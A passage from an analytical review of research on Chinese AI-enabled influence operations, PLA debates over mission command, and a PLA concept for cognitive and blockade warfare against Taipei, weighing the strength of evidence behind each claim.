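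It is less clear how far GoLaxy had got. The Record described its personas as already operating in Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Axios wrote only that the company "seems to be" using generative AI there. GoLaxy denied the allegations. A company that wants government contracts has good reason to exaggerate, and the published accounts do not measure whether the personas changed anyone's mind. According to the documents, GoLaxy had ties to military and civilian intelligence, but they do not show that the PLA had Li's system.

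They may instead point to a part of the business that the work on Li hardly covers. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of Chinese companies that monitor and manage public opinion, places GoLaxy in a large commercial market. Most of these companies focus on opinion inside China, but some have expanded to Western social media. An analyst who mainly reads PLA journals could easily miss these firms.

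OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also suggests that contractors carry out some influence operations. In June 2026 the company said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. The operators of one group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish whom it worked for.

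The language forecast holds up well here. Operators wrote their instructions in Chinese and received comments in English, and the second group also asked for Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese of Taiwan. One work report recommended building trustworthy everyday personas on Facebook, much as Base 311's staff had advised in 2018. The evidence on the Party's constraints is mixed. Electricity bills are a real American grievance rather than a Party slogan, but the group that made cartoons about the technology rivalry told ChatGPT to leave out Xi Jinping.

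The evidence gives less support to the forecasts of greater reach and less human labour. People still directed ChatGPT task by task, although they also had it write code to automate some of the work. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no engagement. OpenAI was itself a target and stood to gain from presenting the campaigns as an attack on American AI, so its admission that they largely failed is more believable than its case for their significance. It also sees only operators who use its models, so it would miss a more capable group that ran a Chinese model on its own computers.

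Neither case shows the PLA using generative AI for influence. The closest evidence comes from *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), which found that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work and that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used foreign and open models. This supports Beauchamp-Mustafaga's view that the PLA could easily get the technology, but it concerns analysing information rather than manipulating opinion.

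## Chinese command and a war over Taiwan

In his work on influence operations, Beauchamp-Mustafaga mostly studied how the PLA might affect an enemy's decisions. Since 2025 he has written more about how the PLA makes its own decisions, and about a Chinese proposal to give cognitive domain operations a leading role in a war over Taiwan.

### Mission command

In RAND's *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?* (2025), Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ivana Ke, Amanda Kerrigan and Edmund J. Burke examined whether the PLA might adopt mission command, in which a superior sets broad guidelines and lets subordinates decide how to act within them. For example, an officer with orders to keep a road open could move troops to defend a bridge without asking first. The PLA has traditionally kept such decisions at higher levels.

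Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) explained in their summary, *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, that the PLA expects new technology and large amounts of battlefield data to put growing demands on commanders. In a fast-moving war, a headquarters that has to approve every move can delay its units, and an enemy who destroys it or jams its communications can leave them without orders. Some PLA researchers therefore want lower-level commanders to make more decisions themselves.

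Besides delegating decisions, the PLA could use AI to cope with too much data. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA wanted AI to support decisions and combine data from different sources. Such software could help a junior officer act alone, but it could also let a senior commander handle more information and keep control.

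Party control is the main obstacle to mission command. At company level and above, a political officer shares responsibility with the commander, according to a US Army paper, T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025). The political officer carries out the Three Warfares and makes sure the unit follows the Party. Mission command would give more freedom to the officers the Party wants to watch. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues thought the dual command structure would slow decisions even if Beijing fully embraced mission command, and that habits of micromanagement could leave frontline units with autonomy in name only.

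Other researchers disagree about how firm the obstacle is. *China's Command Revolution*, a dissertation on the PLA's command reforms, disputes the common expectation that Party control will keep Chinese command rigid. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, found that Xi Jinping's centralisation of power conflicts with mission command, but wrote that PLA doctrine already prescribes it. The RAND team treated its adoption as an open question. Wirth and the RAND team could both be right if the PLA has added mission command to its doctrine without changing how its officers behave.

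Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues set out three futures. In one, Beijing comes to trust its officers and fully adopts mission command. The PLA would then decide faster, adapt better and recover more easily from the loss of a headquarters. The traditional American approach of disabling an enemy's command system would work less well, and Chinese leaders might become more willing to use force.

Partial adoption of delegation could be more dangerous in a crisis. Senior leaders would support delegation, but mid-level commanders would not trust their subordinates, so practice would vary between units, with some performing well and others exceeding their authority. Senior commanders might turn to "skip-echelon" command, bypassing the officers in between to give orders directly to lower units. The United States could face more unexpected crises and would need intelligence on how particular units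 behave.

In the remaining scenario, the Party puts political control first and the PLA resists delegation. Decisions would be slower and worse, and troops might be less willing to fight. The United States would face a PLA as effective as today's or less so.

The authors expected adoption to be "uneven and incomplete", which is closest to the partial case. They advised Washington to design operations that would work in all three futures and to keep crisis channels open with Chinese military leaders. Defense News also quoted their advice that American allies consider what the PLA might learn about command from joint exercises. It's not obvious that limiting the PLA's exposure to good foreign practice would help. It might prevent full adoption, but it might also leave the PLA with the faulty mixture that the authors thought could produce aggressive behaviour without central direction. In their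 own summary, they more cautiously recommend weighing the costs and benefits of any attempt to shape the PLA's choice.

The usefulness of other people's advice also depends on which of these futures occurs. In a November 2026 study of PLA readiness for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jones and colleagues recommended attacking Chinese military networks in wartime to create discord between commanders and political commissars and between levels of command. This advice makes sense against a centralised force, but such attacks would probably achieve less against units used to acting without orders.

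Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News in October 2025 that there was "ample evidence" of Chinese strategists advocating mission command, and that some units were experimenting with it in some exercises. But he said it was "unclear so far how widely" the PLA was adopting it. The report identified it in special operations forces and in warships far from China. These examples are weak evidence of a wider change, because a ship's captain in distant waters can't always consult headquarters and needs some freedom under almost any system.

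He added that PLA advocates believed Beijing could "have its cake and eat it too", with decentralised execution and strong Party control "when it matters". A war over Taiwan would severely test this belief, since Party leaders would probably think control mattered everywhere.

### The decisionmaking primer

*Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking* (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a guide for American policymakers that RAND published in February 2026, also suggests that readers consider who has the authority to make which decisions, along with what information Chinese leaders have and how they analyse it. Zachary Burdette led the paper and Beauchamp-Mustafaga was one of seven authors, so it is weak evidence of his individual views.

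The paper opens with an incident from October 2020, when Chinese officials feared that the US military might provoke a war to influence the presidential election. The fear was baseless, but it grew so strong that senior American officials reassured Beijing that no attack was coming. The paper uses cases like this to argue for "strategic empathy", which means understanding a rival's perspective and constraints. Its framework helps identify the right questions but can't answer them when Beijing keeps its deliberations secret.

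### National total war

Chinese analysis of the war in Ukraine may contain a similar misreading. Early in the war, American officials said publicly that it would probably end quickly. They may simply have been wrong, but according to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga's July 2026 article on Taipei, Chinese military analysts now call the statements a "cognitive smoke bomb", a deliberate deception meant to make Russia underestimate Ukraine.

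The analysts' reading still matters because it supports a strategy Beijing calls "national total war". The Chinese term means building civilian capabilities in peacetime that leaders can turn to military use in a conflict, especially one with the United States. Media organisations and banks, for example, would have to coordinate with the armed forces. This differs from the ordinary meaning of total war, which is war without moral or political limits.

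Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga traced the strategy to an older idea, "systems confrontation". After watching the United States fight in the Gulf in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, the PLA came to see war as a contest between the systems that command and connect forces rather than between the forces themselves. The pandemic then gave Beijing a model for mobilising the whole of society. Leaders of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top research institution, have since said that national total war is part of China's military strategic guideline.

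In Ukraine, Chinese researchers saw the United States help one side with sanctions, satellite communications and declassified intelligence. Beijing knows it can't copy all of this. It lacks a broad alliance network, control over major financial chokepoints and a satellite system as resilient as Starlink, and it publicly admits that it lags in strategic messaging.

### The concept for Taipei

The strategy includes little about how to fight for a particular place. But a March 2025 article in *Military Art*, a restricted PLA journal, proposes "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare", a way to make a large city submit without occupying all of it or annihilating its defenders.

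The proposal never names Taipei. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga inferred that it was the target because the proposal refers to China's legal and emotional claims to the city and to intervention by "the strong enemy", which they took to mean the United States. Their inference is very probably right, but the opening of their article states it as fact.

The concept has three lines of effort. A blockade would cut off supplies and information. The PLA would stop outside aid, striking it on the way if necessary, and destroy command centres and communication hubs. It would also use jamming, cyberattacks and deepfakes to disrupt military networks, news organisations and social media.

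Precision strikes would destroy the city's ability to support military operations. Drones and special forces would attack commanders, key facilities and the people who operate critical equipment. Special forces would also seize power grids and maintenance depots by force or bribery. Long-range artillery would help hit runways, electrical substations and sewage plants. The Chinese authors advised against striking power plants, reservoirs and air traffic control towers because these would be hard to rebuild.

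Cognitive attacks would aim to convince residents that Beijing's cause was just and that their own leaders had behaved badly. Algorithms would send different material to soldiers and civilians, enclosing each group in "information bubbles and echo chambers". The Chinese authors also described "information munitions" hidden in videos and images on Meta's platforms and TikTok. They called cognitive attack the "optimal means" of taking the city.

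The concept uses AI mainly for deepfakes, which appear in both the blockade and the cognitive attacks, and for the targeted delivery of content. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga expected AI to provide further ways of targeting civilians. They described nothing as detailed as Li Bicheng's design for automated personas, and did not report that anyone had built a system for this concept.

The blockade and the cognitive attacks could also interfere with each other. If the PLA knocks out Taipei's social media and electrical substations, its deepfakes will reach fewer people. Perhaps the Chinese authors meant for the PLA to do most of the persuading beforehand, or to leave some channels open. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga explained that complete control of information would protect Beijing's message from competition, but did not discuss how the message would still reach people. They also said little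 about whether attacks on sewage and electricity might make residents angrier and more willing to resist.

Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga explained what was new compared with earlier PLA thinking, which aimed to paralyse an enemy's military information networks and generally avoided civilian targets. The *Military Art* authors made the will to fight the main target, with firepower in support, and treated the whole city as one system. They also gave civilian institutions responsibility for the cognitive effects, under a national body that coordinates them with the PLA. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledged that China had not yet demonstrated coordination on this scale.

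### Cognitive effects in wargames

Most public American wargames concentrate on missiles, ships and aircraft. Studies of Taiwan's will to fight usually rely on surveys in which people imagine how they would react to a war. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga argued that both approaches miss the effect of wartime propaganda. They wanted wargame organisers to stop treating the will to fight as fixed and to judge how attacks change the behaviour of soldiers, civilians and political leaders. They also recommended including Taiwan's All-Out Defense Mobilization Agency and using National Taiwan University's indicators of social resilience.

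It is hard to decide how large the effects should be. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and his co-authors had acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how much influence campaigns achieve. Wang and Wiley (2026), *Inside China's Cognitive Campaign to Break Taiwan's Will to Fight*, a podcast episode about the article, still discussed whether cognitive attacks on Taiwan would work. If an umpire decides that a deepfake lowers morale by a fifth, the game will return that guess as a result. But keeping the will to fight fixed is also a guess, because it assumes that the effect is zero. Running the same game with several values would at least show whether the outcome depends on the size of the effect.

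Some of their advice doesn't depend on solving this problem. They suggested that Taiwan consider how to defend major media and communications facilities as well as military and government sites, and that its partners plan to protect aid deliveries under fire. Both would be useful against an ordinary blockade.

### What Chinese military writing can prove

Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga said the concept is not doctrine, but argued that analysts should take it seriously because the Central Military Commission oversees *Military Art*, the proposal fits China's highest-level strategy, and its authors hold relevant posts. One of them, Senior Colonel Cheng Jinming, leads a research institute at the Academy of Military Science. Another teaches at a college of the People's Armed Police, which helps control the population in China and could do the same in Taiwan.

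These are good reasons to think the PLA considers the idea worth debating, but they don't show that commanders have accepted it. Restricted circulation may let authors write more frankly, but they still have their own ideas to promote. Outsiders see few of the journal's articles, so they can't easily tell whether a proposal has many rivals or what other officers thought of it.

Better sources are scarce. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, pointed out that the PLA's only authoritative textbook on campaigns dates from 2006, before the PLA reorganised into joint theatre commands. The most authoritative edition of its main strategy textbook dates from 2013. The Central Military Commission issued new guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but has not released the full text. This makes a detailed article from 2025 more valuable, and Morris ranked *Military Art* as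 one of the two most authoritative journals. He also wrote that journals are no substitute for doctrine, and that even doctrinal texts are "guideposts, not predictors, of behavior". Morris thanked Beauchamp-Mustafaga, among nine people, for comments on drafts, so their views are not entirely independent.

The Taipei article also left out caveats from Beauchamp-Mustafaga's earlier work. In it, he and Wang wrote that China had worked to turn its ideas into capabilities, first with social media manipulation against Taiwan's 2018 election and "more recently against Vietnam". His earlier evidence about Taiwan was circumstantial, and his evidence about Vietnam came mainly from a student's thesis.

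The two authors named two signs that would help show whether the PLA was adopting the concept: its use in future exercises focused on Taiwan, and continued investment in the cognitive capabilities it needs. Exercises would be the better evidence, because the PLA was funding research on cognitive warfare long before 2025 and further spending would fit many other concepts too. But exercises are becoming harder to follow. Morris described Chinese rules from February 2025 that restrict what people may publish online about undisclosed military matters, including drills.

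An exercise also would not prove that the PLA could carry out the plan. Jones and colleagues wrote that corruption in the PLA could lead to falsified training certificates and evaluation reports. Ma (2026), reporting on the CSIS study in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, noted that China has not fought a major war for nearly 50 years.

The CSIS study drew partly on interviews with military personnel from six places, including Taiwan, who had dealt with the PLA directly. These interviews are a useful check on what Chinese officers write, although Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses to balance other studies. They expected the PLA to have trouble with joint operations and with striking targets it had not planned for. The Taipei concept would require both, because it combines several kinds of forces and depends partly on killing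 commanders, who can move. Their doubts about China's ability to fight far from home matter less here, since Taiwan is close to the mainland.

Researchers can sometimes link Chinese military writing to PLA practice. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) traced how lessons that Chinese analysts drew from drone warfare in Ukraine entered the PLA's training, procurement and force structure. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, writing sixteen months after the *Military Art* proposal appeared, offered no comparable evidence that the Taipei concept had affected PLA practice.
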